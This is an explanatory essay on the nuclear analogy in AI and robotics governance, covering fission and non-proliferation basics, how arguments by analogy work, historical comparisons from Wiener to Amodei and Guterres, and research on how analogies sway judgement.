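# Nuclear technology as an analogy for robotics and advanced AI: uses, limits and historical tests

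## What is being compared: nuclear technology, robots and advanced AI

A nuclear analogy for artificial intelligence (AI) is an argument from some part of nuclear history or technology to a conclusion about AI or robots. People have drawn the comparison since the 1940s, when the atomic bomb and the electronic computer were both new, and today they use it to argue for specific policies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear precedent. The proposals Hatz mentions include an international oversight body for AI, a government crash programme like the Manhattan Project (the American wartime effort that built the bomb) and a research network like CERN, the European physics laboratory. Critics mostly reply that the two technologies differ too much, but whether they do depends on which part of "nuclear" and which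 part of "AI" a speaker means.

### Fission, reactors and bombs

Fission is the splitting of an atom's nucleus. When a neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus breaks into two smaller ones and releases energy and a few more neutrons. These can split other nuclei, creating a chain reaction. How the reaction develops depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. After n rounds, a single fission has grown to kⁿ. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and runs at steady power if k is exactly 1. If k is 2, about eighty rounds are enough to split a kilogram of uranium, and they take roughly a millionth of a second in total.

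Reactor operators hold k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, at 1. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *What is a Chain Reaction?*, they do this by keeping some neutrons away from the uranium-235, and the steady heat makes steam for a generator. Bomb designers want k well above 1 for an instant.

Both need fissile material, meaning uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Uranium is common and is found in almost all soil, water and rock (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Fissile Materials Basics*, 2009). But only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction by itself. Raising the share of uranium-235, a process called enrichment, is difficult and expensive because the two kinds of atom are almost identical. The Union of Concerned Scientists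 considers enrichment the main barrier to a uranium bomb. Reactors create plutonium from uranium, and a chemical plant then has to extract it from the highly radioactive spent fuel.

The US Department of Energy's *Beyond Oppenheimer* (2023) describes reactors and bombs as completely different, partly because power stations use uranium containing 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and weapons use uranium containing over 90 percent. That is a fair description of the machines but less true of the industry behind them, because the plants that enrich reactor fuel can, with some reconfiguration, enrich uranium for bombs. Some new reactor designs need fuel enriched to between 5 and 20 percent. The Department of Energy places this well below weapons grade, while the Union of Concerned Scientists thinks it is probably usable in a weapon, in larger quantities. Both can be right, since "weapons grade" and "usable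 in a weapon" are different standards. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, argues in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay. Governments negotiated that line rather than deriving it from physics.

### From 1938 to nine nuclear-armed states

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission in 1938. On 2 December 1942 a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi ran the first controlled chain reaction, at the University of Chicago's football stadium. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945 and dropped two in August, a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. Civilian nuclear power started in December 1951, when an experimental reactor in Idaho lit four light bulbs.

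In December 1953 President Eisenhower gave his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations, proposing that countries share civilian nuclear technology under an international agency. Governments founded that agency, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear energy and uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that nobody diverts civilian material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which came into force in 1970, limits nuclear weapons to five recognised states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and offers other states peaceful technology and a promise to pursue disarmament.

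India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel now have the bomb too, bringing the total to nine states. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the nine held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, almost 86 percent of them American or Russian. New START, the last treaty that capped those two arsenals, expired the following month without a replacement. Röhrlich notes that several of the people who built the early nuclear order believed they could not stop the spread of nuclear weapons at all, so nine may be fewer than they expected.

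### Frontier AI, superintelligence and robots

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Engineers train these models on examples rather than writing their abilities by hand. They feed the examples to a network of simple units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the network gets something wrong. Each strength is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts, divides the process into stages. Developers first collect and clean the data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones, and then connect it to tools and a user interface.

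Compute, the processing power those chips supply, is the expensive input. Revell (2026) reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI trained its GPT-6 Astra model on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips. The research group Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. During 2025, however, more of the improvement in models came from post-training, and from letting them compute for longer before they answer, than from making them bigger.

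Training an advanced AI model produces a file containing the model's weights, a long list of numbers. Anyone who obtains a copy can run the model on far fewer chips than its training took. If a developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall them.

Superintelligence would be AI that far surpasses humans in nearly every intellectual task. People distinguish it from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Hatz defines as AI with human-level cognitive abilities. People use the term AGI loosely, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared in September 2026 that it had arrived. Superintelligence is still hypothetical, and many of the most alarming nuclear comparisons are about it rather than any existing model.

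Robotics and AI overlap but are distinct. A robot is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world, and AI is one way to control it. Many factory robots repeat a fixed programme, and a chatbot has no body. The overlap is growing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that control robots, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as general-purpose AI. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. It need not involve frontier AI. Some existing missiles use quite simple software to circle until they detect a radar and then dive on it. A treaty on autonomous weapons would therefore cover a class of arms, as nuclear treaties do, while a treaty on frontier AI would cover a technology that also has civilian uses, such as writing letters and diagnosing illness.

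Armed forces now use AI in the systems that command their nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda report the current assumption that its main role there is support work, such as maintenance and training, rather than launch decisions. Concerns about this use are about nuclear weapons themselves and don't depend on an analogy with AI.

### Four nuclear things, two kinds of claim

Hatz found that writers on AI use the word "nuclear" for a variety of precedents. Most of them come down to four.

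- The discovery of fission and the years just after it, when scientists could see a dangerous technology coming before it existed. People who expect superintelligence tend to see themselves in those scientists.
- The bomb, a weapon that changes the balance of power between states. Talk of AI arms races and AI deterrence starts here.
- The reactor, a useful machine that can fail badly. It is the model for proposals about licensing, accident reporting and liability.
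- The institutions, chiefly the IAEA and the NPT, which people hold up as templates for an AI agency or an AI treaty.

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology can easily confuse weapons with civilian material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear material, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons, and no international body controls the arsenals of the nine nuclear-armed states. A familiar argument is that AI needs its own IAEA because it may be as dangerous as the bomb. To justify that model, its proponents would have to show that AI resembles reactor fuel.

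A second distinction applies to all four. Some people make only a claim of significance, that AI matters as much as nuclear technology, and draw no policy from it. Others make a claim of transfer, that what worked or failed for nuclear technology will work or fail for AI. Röhrlich mentions an example of each. The first is a statement, signed by hundreds of experts, that put controlling AI risk on a level with preventing nuclear war. The second is from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for regulating AI. Either kind of claim can be true without the other. AI could matter more than the bomb even if inspections prove useless against it, or it could be a fairly ordinary industry that would still do well to copy the way nuclear engineers report accidents.

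Hatz argues that critics who list differences miss much of the comparison's purpose. In Hatz's view, it supplies concepts such as deterrence, offers warnings about what not to do, and makes ambitious proposals discussable because serious people once discussed something similar. This seems right about concepts and ambitious proposals, since neither use requires AI to behave like uranium. Warnings, however, depend on the two cases being similar in the relevant way. The argument that a plan for international control of AI will fail because international control of the atom failed in 1946 holds only if whatever made the earlier plan fail is present again.

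### How an argument by analogy works and fails

Paul Bartha, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), sets out the bare form in three steps:

1. The source S (here, something nuclear) resembles the target T (here, AI) in certain known respects.
2. S has some further feature Q.
3. Therefore T has Q as well, or something similar.

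Good and bad arguments share this form. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that some also have moons. He concluded that they might well have inhabitants too. The similarities were all real, but he had no reason to think that they had anything to do with life. Counting similarities does not solve this problem, because irrelevant ones are easy to find.

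In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a remedy. She separated the resemblances between source and target from the relations among features within the source, and required those relations to be causal, so that the similarities are the ones that produced the outcome. An argument then fails once someone shows that the target lacks an essential part of that causal story. Bartha's own version, from 2010, has two tests. In the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the feature that the arguer projects onto the target, and no critical difference may stop the same connection from holding in the target. Whether a difference is critical depends on the conclusion, so the same difference can defeat one argument but not another.

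Bartha considers Hesse's causal rule slightly too strict and cites Benjamin Franklin as an example. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory. He knew of no cause linking them to a thirteenth, attraction to metal points, but correctly predicted that lightning would have it too. A strong enough correlation can therefore substitute for a known cause. However, Franklin could test his prediction, while the nuclear age happened only once, a limitation that Hatz also finds historians raising, and a single case can't establish a correlation. Hesse's demand for a cause therefore still largely applies to nuclear analogies. Even an argument that meets it may establish only that a conclusion is worth investigating.

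### A worked example: from uranium to chips

A common argument, in brief, is that governments controlled uranium, which is scarce, so they can control AI by controlling AI chips, which are also scarce.

Uranium is found nearly everywhere, so the opening premise that it is scarce is false. Enriched uranium and plutonium are scarce because making them takes rare and costly industrial plant. This correction helps the argument, since silicon is common too. Advanced chips are scarce because so few companies can make them. "Governments controlled it" is also too strong, given nine nuclear-armed states and the illicit transfer of enrichment technology from Pakistan to North Korea and Iran. A fairer version would be that fissile material is hard to make, that control over it slowed the spread of the bomb, and that control over chips would therefore slow the spread of dangerous AI. Anyone who argues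 this way assumes at least four things.

1. Control over the material did the slowing. It surely did some of it; the Union of Concerned Scientists calls the lack of usable material the main constraint on building nuclear weapons. But Hatz also reports an argument that the NPT became possible only when the superpowers, each exposed to the other's weapons, both wanted to stop anyone else from joining them. The more of the work politics did, the less scarcity can be expected to do for AI.
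2. Dangerous AI depends on chips in the way that bombs depend on fissile material. Every additional bomb takes more material. A model needs its hundred thousand chips for training, and after that a thief can copy the weights. A developer can also train one model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used it to fine-tune a model for about $10,000, on top of whatever the model's pre-training had cost.
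3. Inspectors can find chips and count them. Chips give off no radiation, which makes hidden ones harder to detect.
4. Enough governments will agree to let the inspectors in.

The analogy seems most likely to fail on the copying of model weights, which has no nuclear equivalent, since plutonium cannot be copied. How much this matters depends on the conclusion being drawn, as Bartha's second test would suggest. Copying seriously weakens the claim that chip controls would permanently keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. It does much less to weaken the narrower claim that governments could use chips to see who is training the largest new models.

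Different parts of an argument by analogy need different kinds of evidence. The written record can show who compared AI or robots with the bomb and why, but not whether they were right. Surveys and experiments can measure whether hearing the comparison changes what people believe or support. Comparing the features of the two technologies can help find critical differences. Evidence about causes has to come from case histories of the atomic scientists who tried to foresee and contain the bomb, and of the diplomats who later negotiated over it.

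Researchers can use measurements to find out whether inspectors could track chips as they track fissile material. They can use formal models of racing and deterrence to work out what would follow if governments and companies behaved as the modeller assumes. Checking old nuclear forecasts against events gives some idea of how far to trust experts on a young technology. More than 400 commercial reactors now operate around the world, and decades of operating experience allow engineers to compare the accident rates they once calculated with the accidents that happened. The results of that comparison would be useful to an AI regulator considering the same methods.

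## The written record: who has compared robots and AI with the bomb, and for what purpose

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compared automatic machines with the atomic bomb in 1948, before anyone had coined the term "artificial intelligence". People have repeated the comparison ever since, some because they wanted governments to ban a class of weapons and others because they wanted their own government to get the technology first.

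### Wiener, 1947 to 1950

During the Second World War, Wiener worked on anti-aircraft guns. A shell takes time to arrive, so the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be, and Wiener devised a mathematical way to predict that position from the aircraft's past track. After the war, a scientist working on guided missiles at an aircraft company asked him for a copy of one of his wartime papers. Wiener refused, and the *Atlantic Monthly* printed his reply.

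Wiener (1947), in *A Scientist Rebels*, gave the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as his reason for refusing to give a company his paper. The bombing had shown him that supplying scientific information is not necessarily an innocent act. To him, the experience of the people who built the bomb suggested that scientists on such projects end up handing unlimited power to those they trust least with it. The letter's analogy is between two groups of scientists. The physicists had given their work away and lost any say over it, and Wiener did not want to do the same with his. He also called the guided missile a "still imperfect supplement to the atom bomb", but this is hardly an analogy, since a missile can carry a bomb. He admitted that the company could get the paper elsewhere if it tried hard enough, so he can't have expected his refusal to stop any missiles.

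The comparison with automation came the next year. In *Cybernetics*, his book on control and communication in animals and machines, Wiener (1948) described a fast computer that takes readings from artificial sense organs, such as photocells and thermometers, and drives motors in response. Enough of these together would make a factory without workers. Wiener wrote that "long before Nagasaki" he had seen in this "another social potentiality of unheard-of importance for good and for evil".

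He was worried about economic harm. He argued that machines do the work of slaves, and that people who compete with slave labour have to accept its conditions. After the first industrial revolution devalued the human arm, he expected the second to devalue the brain, at least for simple and routine decisions, until the average person had nothing to sell that was worth anyone's money. Time's *In Man's Image*, a review of the book, brought the Nagasaki passage to general readers by quoting it under the heading "Nothing to Sell".

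Wiener used the comparison to stress the importance of automation and drew no policy from the nuclear case. His answer to automation was a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he took his warning to the trade unions. One or two senior people in the CIO, an American union federation, listened sympathetically but could not act on it. He opposed suppressing the research because, if responsible researchers stopped, the work would pass to the most irresponsible and venal engineers. The best he could suggest was that researchers inform the public and keep their own work in fields remote from war, such as physiology. He saw only "a very slight hope" that the good would outweigh the harm.

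In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a popular book that he revised in 1954, Wiener (1950) complained that Americans had talked endlessly about their "know-how" since discovering the bomb but had very little "know-what", the ability to decide what they wanted it for. He argued that a person with a proper sense of tragedy would approach the splitting of the atom with fear and would not calmly hand a machine the choice between good and evil.

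Wiener distinguished two ways in which that could go wrong. A machine that cannot learn will carry out its instructions literally, like the charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*. A father wishes for money, and the charm grants it by killing his son, whose employer pays him the sum as consolation. A machine that can learn is like a genie let out of a bottle, and need not make the decisions its owners would have made. This second worry is close to what AI researchers now call the alignment problem. But Wiener thought the machines of his day were far too crude to take control of anything. He was more afraid that people would use them, or equally mechanical political methods, to control everyone else.

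### Joy, 2000: the bomb as the easier case

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, used nuclear weapons mainly as a contrast in *Why the future doesn’t need us*, an essay for *Wired* magazine (Joy, 2000). He warned about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). Joy argued that accidents and abuses of these technologies would be within reach of individuals or small groups, because "they will not require large facilities or rare raw materials".

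The other half of the argument is that a robot or organism that copies itself can turn a small mistake into a large one, whereas a bomb explodes only once. The Register (2000), reporting on the essay that March, took this to be Joy's main concern and his reason for thinking these technologies more dangerous than twentieth-century weapons of mass destruction. Joy concluded that researchers should give up some lines of work.

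Joy's argument rests on a contrast between robots and bombs, so it depends less on nuclear history than an argument from likeness would. He had to show only that whatever made bombs hard to get would not limit access to robots. Because the contrast concerns only who could get the technology, he needed separate grounds for thinking that a self-copying machine is possible and could do comparable harm. It also creates a problem for his remedy, because if dangerous work needs no large plant or rare material, inspectors have little to look for and a promise to give up the work is hard to check.

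### The letter of 2015

The researchers who signed the best-known open letter on military robots met the same difficulty. They announced it on 28 July 2015 at the opening of a large AI conference in Buenos Aires, and the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) page, where the text is hosted, now shows 34,378 signatures. The signers had in mind machines such as armed quadcopters that search for people who meet certain criteria and kill them. They excluded cruise missiles and drones whose targets a human chooses. Their argument runs roughly like this:

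1. Armies could deploy such weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power pushes ahead, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
3. The weapons need no costly or scarce raw materials, so every significant power will mass-produce them, and they will become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow".
4. They will then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who will find them ideal for assassination or for killing members of one ethnic group.
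5. Governments should therefore ban offensive autonomous weapons that are beyond meaningful human control.

The 2015 open letter on autonomous weapons mentions nuclear weapons three times, each time for a different purpose. First, it passes on other people's description of autonomous weapons as warfare's third revolution, with gunpowder and the bomb as the first two, though it doesn't name those people or quite make the claim itself. Second, it contrasts the two technologies, because autonomous weapons don't require the costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials that nuclear weapons do. Third, it cites as a precedent the support of most physicists for the treaty against nuclear weapons in space.

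The first two uses are compatible, because one is about how much a weapon changes war and the other is about who can obtain it. A weapon could match the bomb in the first respect and differ completely in the second. But the second use makes nuclear arms control a weaker model for the ban, since much of that system works by tracking scarce material, and the signers had just said there was none to track. Their main model was the prohibition of chemical and biological weapons, which fits better because those weapons don't depend on a rare ingredient like enriched uranium either.

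The most thorough criticism came from inside the field, in Ganascia, Tessier and Powers's *On the Autonomy and Threat of “Killer Robots”* (2018), which went through the letter line by line and disputed nearly all of it, including its claim of a revolution in warfare. They argued that gunpowder and the bomb each greatly increased firepower, whereas autonomy increases only the distance between soldier and target, so the right comparisons are the bow and arrow, the musket and the bomber drone.

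That criticism is fair if "revolution" means firepower. However, Ganascia and colleagues also describe a change unrelated to range. For centuries soldiers have aimed at particular targets, whereas with an autonomous weapon someone specifies a kind of target in advance and a rule selects the individual targets. They concede that this seems terrifying, and it may better deserve to be called a revolution than anything in the letter.

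Their second objection is that the arms race and the cheap Kalashnikovs are each plausible alone but implausible together. If only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, the weapons will be too expensive to spread quickly. Nuclear weapons did start an arms race, and few states acquired them. But the objection confuses the cost of inventing a weapon with the cost of copying it. Ganascia and colleagues partly concede this, granting that some of these weapons might be easy to replicate once the information technology exists, and that civilian firms were by then ahead of the military in developing it.

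The critics' argument about the history of science is stronger. The signers had written that chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons, but French and German chemists built many of them in the First World War. The critics credit the later ban to public horror rather than to scientists, and add that many great physicists worked in military nuclear laboratories. This doesn't refute the signers' narrower statement about space weapons, but it does undermine the idea that scientists avoid weapons work.

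The letter's forecast of "years, not decades" looks better than the critics' view of timing. The critics thought it far from obvious that such weapons were feasible in the near future, suggested that technical problems might delay them "perhaps indefinitely", and wrote that states were not racing to deploy them. In July 2026 Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026), a UN News report, described killer robots as already the norm on the battlefield. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the Security Council in November that algorithms reportedly shape more and more life-and-death decisions, and that both states and non-state armed groups can obtain such capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Guterres was still asking governments to begin negotiating a treaty. "Killer robot" is a loose term, however, and a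 system that recommends targets to an officer falls outside the letter's definition.

### The letter of 2017

Industry followed the researchers two years later with the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, dated 20 August 2017. IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons* counted 116 signers from 26 countries, all founders of robotics or AI companies, and described the focus on industry as an attempt to get the UN to act. Elon Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, both signed.

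The founders were less cautious. They wrote that autonomous weapons "threaten to become the third revolution in warfare" (quoted in Common Dreams, 2017), a sentence that doesn't attribute the description to anyone else. It also no longer mentions gunpowder and the bomb, so readers must already know what the first two revolutions were. DW reported that the founders spoke out because, as companies whose technology others might repurpose for weapons, they felt "especially responsible". Wiener had said something similar about his own work in 1947, though he had backed it by refusing to hand over a paper.

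### From killer robots to superintelligence

In 2023 the comparison moved from machines that armies might use to AI that might escape anyone's control. That May, the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers included leading academics and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), an essay on how nuclear analogies mislead AI policy, cites the statement as an example of people equating the risks of AI and nuclear war. That reading is slightly stronger than the statement's wording. A risk can deserve attention alongside nuclear war without being as likely or as deadly, and the signers proposed no policy.

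Earlier in the same month as the extinction statement, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence projects would probably need something like the IAEA, able to inspect systems and require audits. This assumes that a nuclear institution could be a model for AI, an assumption that has to be judged against the history of international control. The extinction statement compared the risk from AI with nuclear war, whereas OpenAI's comparison was with an agency that mostly inspects civilian fuel and reactors.

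Officials in Washington then cited a different piece of nuclear history, the Manhattan Project, as a success to repeat. Gibbons reports that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a crash programme modelled on the project to win the race to advanced AI. In February 2025 the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" on a visit to Oak Ridge, the Tennessee laboratory that grew out of the original project. Wiener had used the same events to explain why he would not cooperate.

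At Davos in January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, likened selling advanced AI chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He was more careful that June in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, where he wrote that the best analogy for regulating AI at present is with cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are useful but can kill many people if badly designed or run. He proposed mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research), and a government power to block a release. He thought the most powerful systems might, perhaps soon, look "more like weaponizable nuclear materials" and need harsher rules, but he did not want policy to get ahead of the danger.

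On foreign policy, the essay applies the nuclear comparison to the present. Amodei wrote that AI resets geopolitics "like nuclear weapons, but potentially even more so", and that a country three years behind might be like medieval swordsmen facing a modern army. He therefore argued that democracies should share chips and chip-making equipment among themselves and deny them to adversaries. The same essay compares AI to an aeroplane when it discusses domestic policy. The two comparisons are compatible, because an invention may shift the balance of power long before it threatens humanity as a whole, but they show how far the choice of comparison depends on the policy being defended. Wiener had also worried that abstaining would leave the field to worse people, yet he concluded that scientists should stay away from military work.

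The comparison has since become ordinary diplomatic language. AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026), published on 16 September, reported on Ivonne A-Baki, a diplomat from Ecuador and Lebanon whom Tonga had nominated. According to *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a version of the story in the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas, she said that the world was close to a third world war in which both AI and nuclear weapons would be threats, and that the United States and China had to agree on the technology's future. In the remarks themselves, she made two separate demands, that humanity give up nuclear weapons and that it regulate AI, and she did not propose any nuclear rule as a model for regulating AI.

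In his November speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the technologies people trust most, including aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, earned that trust because governments held their makers to account. His precedent is nuclear power, which supports a much more modest policy programme than the bomb does.

### Four uses

People have compared robots and AI with the bomb to claim importance, raise alarm, justify control or justify a race. Most did more than one of these at once.

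| Date | Who | Which part of nuclear history | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Wiener, letter | Hiroshima and the scientists behind the bomb | Alarm, as a reason for refusing to help |
| 1948 | Wiener, *Cybernetics* | The bomb | Importance, alarm |
| 2000 | Joy | Scarce materials and large plants, as a contrast | Alarm, control |
| 2015 | AI and robotics researchers | The bomb, scarce materials, arms treaties | Alarm, control |
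| 2017 | Company founders | The bomb, by implication | Alarm, control |
| 2023 | Signers of the extinction statement | Nuclear war | Importance, alarm |
| 2023 | OpenAI's leaders | The IAEA | Control |
| 2024 | US-China commission | The Manhattan Project | Race |
| 2025 | Wright | The Manhattan Project | Importance, race |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Selling weapons to a hostile state | Control of exports, race |
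| June 2026 | Amodei, essay | The bomb, weapons material | Importance, control, race |
| September 2026 | A-Baki | Nuclear weapons | Alarm, control |
| November 2026 | Guterres | Nuclear energy | Control |

Supporters of control and supporters of a race rarely cite the same events. Those who favor control cite treaties, inspectors and materials, mostly from after 1945. Those who favor a race cite the wartime project, when there was no treaty and the Americans believed they were racing Germany. Export controls fit both arguments because they slow the spread of a technology and preserve the leader's advantage.

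Critics of the analogy also use it. Gibbons points out that an American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and that the heads of a few AI companies likewise individually decide whether to release models that other people might use to cause mass harm. On this view, the comparison is helpful as a warning against leaving such decisions to one person.

The table lists famous texts rather than a representative sample, so it can't establish a trend, even though all its race entries date from 2024 or later. Somebody may well have called for an AI Manhattan Project in an obscure journal decades ago. Gibbons writes that the nuclear analogy has beaten at least fifty rivals and is now ubiquitous. That matches the impression one gets from reading about AI policy, but Gibbons supports it with a string of examples, which can't show how common the analogy is.

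### Who gains from the comparison

When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted fresh accusations that the company wanted strict rules to lock in its dominance, or that it was using frightening scenarios as marketing. A large company can pay for compulsory testing more easily than a small one, so strict rules could protect its position. Frightening scenarios could work as marketing because a product that might rival the atomic bomb sounds like a good investment. Critics have a further reason to be suspicious of a call to race, since it can bring public money or shut out foreign competitors.

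The lock-in charge has some merit, but less than its supporters tend to think. Amodei would apply the tests only to models above a threshold of compute, so the burden would fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals rather than on small firms, and the government could block Anthropic's own releases. But a newcomer would reach the threshold just as it began to compete seriously. The essay also uses the milder comparison for rules that would bind Anthropic and the nuclear one for rules that would hold back its Chinese competitors. Self-interest would produce that pattern, but so would a sincere belief that AI is manageable at home and dangerous in the hands of autocrats.

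Some people in the industry say that AI needs better publicity, and Amodei answers that the public is worried because the risks are real. He does not address the complaint that the gloomy warnings are themselves publicity, and his answer would not persuade a critic who believes this.

The stronger reply is that many people who make the comparison have nothing to sell. Wiener is the clearest case. According to a biography review in The New York Review of Books, he decided after the bombings to have nothing more to do with government or industry, while his friend John von Neumann went on accepting government money. Steve Heims, who wrote the introduction to the 1989 edition of *The Human Use of Human Beings*, says that Wiener avoided any agency or corporate funding that might compromise his independence. Wiener made the comparison decades before there was an AI industry, so companies cannot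 have invented it to sell AI.

People with nothing to sell could still have other interests, however. The New York Review of Books notes that Wiener's refusal to share his paper made him famous again at 52. The signers of the 2015 letter were open about wanting to protect their field from a public backlash. A-Baki was one of eight candidates for a job. Wright runs the department that owns the Oak Ridge laboratory and would presumably get much of the work in a second Manhattan Project. It can even be hard to tell whose motives are in question. Ganascia and colleagues complained that nothing distinguishes the people who wrote the 2015 letter from those who only signed it, and suspected from the tensions in the text that it had been negotiated.

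People's motives for comparing AI with the bomb don't show whether the comparison is correct. A company may profit from a correct comparison, and even someone who loses by speaking out can be wrong, as Wiener was about guided missiles. He gave up money and influence to say that their only practical use was to kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and that they could not protect civilians at home. Cities now rely on guided missiles to shoot down missiles fired at them.

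## Surveys and experiments on what the comparison does to people's judgement

People who compare AI with nuclear weapons usually want to change what others believe or support, and psychologists and pollsters can measure whether they succeed. Pollsters have asked many times how people rank AI against nuclear war as a danger and whether they support nuclear-style rules for AI, but the answers don't show whether hearing the comparison changes people's views. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which some people read about AI with a nuclear analogy and others read the same text without it. The evidence on persuasion therefore comes from experiments on other analogies and on other messages about AI.

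### Irrelevant reminders

In *Seeing the past in the present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich tested whether a superficial resemblance to something familiar can change a decision. He asked 14 sportswriters and 18 college football coaches to rate invented players. They gave higher ratings to players whose descriptions included an irrelevant comparison with a current professional in the same position.

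Gilovich asked 42 political science students how to respond to an invented international crisis. One version contained reminders of the 1930s, when Britain and France gave in to Hitler at Munich, and another contained reminders of Vietnam. The reminders were trivial details, such as whether refugees fled in railway boxcars or small boats. Students who read the 1930s version leaned more towards intervention.

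Forty-two students is a small sample, and they faced no consequences for their advice about an invented crisis. Real debates do look similar, though. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American hawks called Saddam Hussein a new Hitler and doves warned of another Vietnam. Researchers have found that people's support for military intervention correlates with the historical analogies they prefer, but the causation could run either way, since someone who already wants to intervene will probably find Hitler the better comparison.

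Gilovich could call his reminders irrelevant because he had planted them. Nobody can do that with the similarities between AI and the bomb, because people dispute which ones matter. Even if the nuclear comparison greatly changed people's judgement, an experiment could not show whether it had misled or informed them. Polls have the same limitation, since a large majority could believe that AI is like the bomb and be wrong.

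### How leaders choose an analogy

Unlike Gilovich's students, presidents choose their own analogies. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong used declassified documents and interviews to study how American officials chose theirs when they decided to fight in Vietnam in 1965. In *Analogies at War* (1992), he argues that leaders use an analogy to work out what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what to do. He says they also use it to judge whether an option is likely to succeed, whether it is morally right and how dangerous it is.

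Officials had several precedents to choose from. Munich suggested that giving way would invite more aggression. Korea suggested that American troops could save South Vietnam, but also that pushing too far would bring in China, as it had in 1950. George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued from the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 that the United States would lose too, but failed to persuade President Johnson. Khong thinks the Korean analogy explains the decision best because it accounts for how Johnson intervened as well as why. Johnson escalated gradually and avoided heavier attacks that might have provoked China.

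Khong found that officials used the same analogies in private as in public. This is some evidence that the analogies shaped their decisions and were not just chosen afterwards to sell the policy, although officials could also have used them in private to convince each other. Khong also found that officials tended to pick precedents for superficial similarities and keep using them despite contrary evidence, which fits Gilovich's results.

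If AI policymakers behave in the same way, their decisions depend a good deal on which part of nuclear history they think of first. They will ask how to win if they think of the Manhattan Project, and whom to inspect if they think of the IAEA. But Khong's evidence comes from one war and a small group of officials. Most of those officials had lived through the events they cited, whereas hardly anyone now working on AI policy remembers the 1940s.

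### Listing several analogies instead of one

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting methods, tested a possible remedy. Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Experts list as many similar past cases as they can.
2. They rate how similar each case is to the one they want to forecast.
3. They match the outcome of each past case to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
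4. An administrator, rather than the expert, derives a forecast from these answers.

In a test of structured analogies, experts predicted what the parties to eight conflicts would decide. Experts using unaided judgement were right 32 percent of the time, only slightly better than chance. Those using structured analogies were right 46 percent of the time, and 60 percent if they thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Letting experts collaborate did not help.

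Experts' confidence was a poor guide to the accuracy of their unaided judgement. INFORMS's *Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, a summary of related work by the pair, reports that 68 high-confidence forecasts were right 28 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for 35 low-confidence ones.

The improvement is modest, since more than half of the structured forecasts were still wrong. The 60 percent figure is also hard to interpret, because experts who can name several close cases and have worked on one of them may forecast better whatever method they use.

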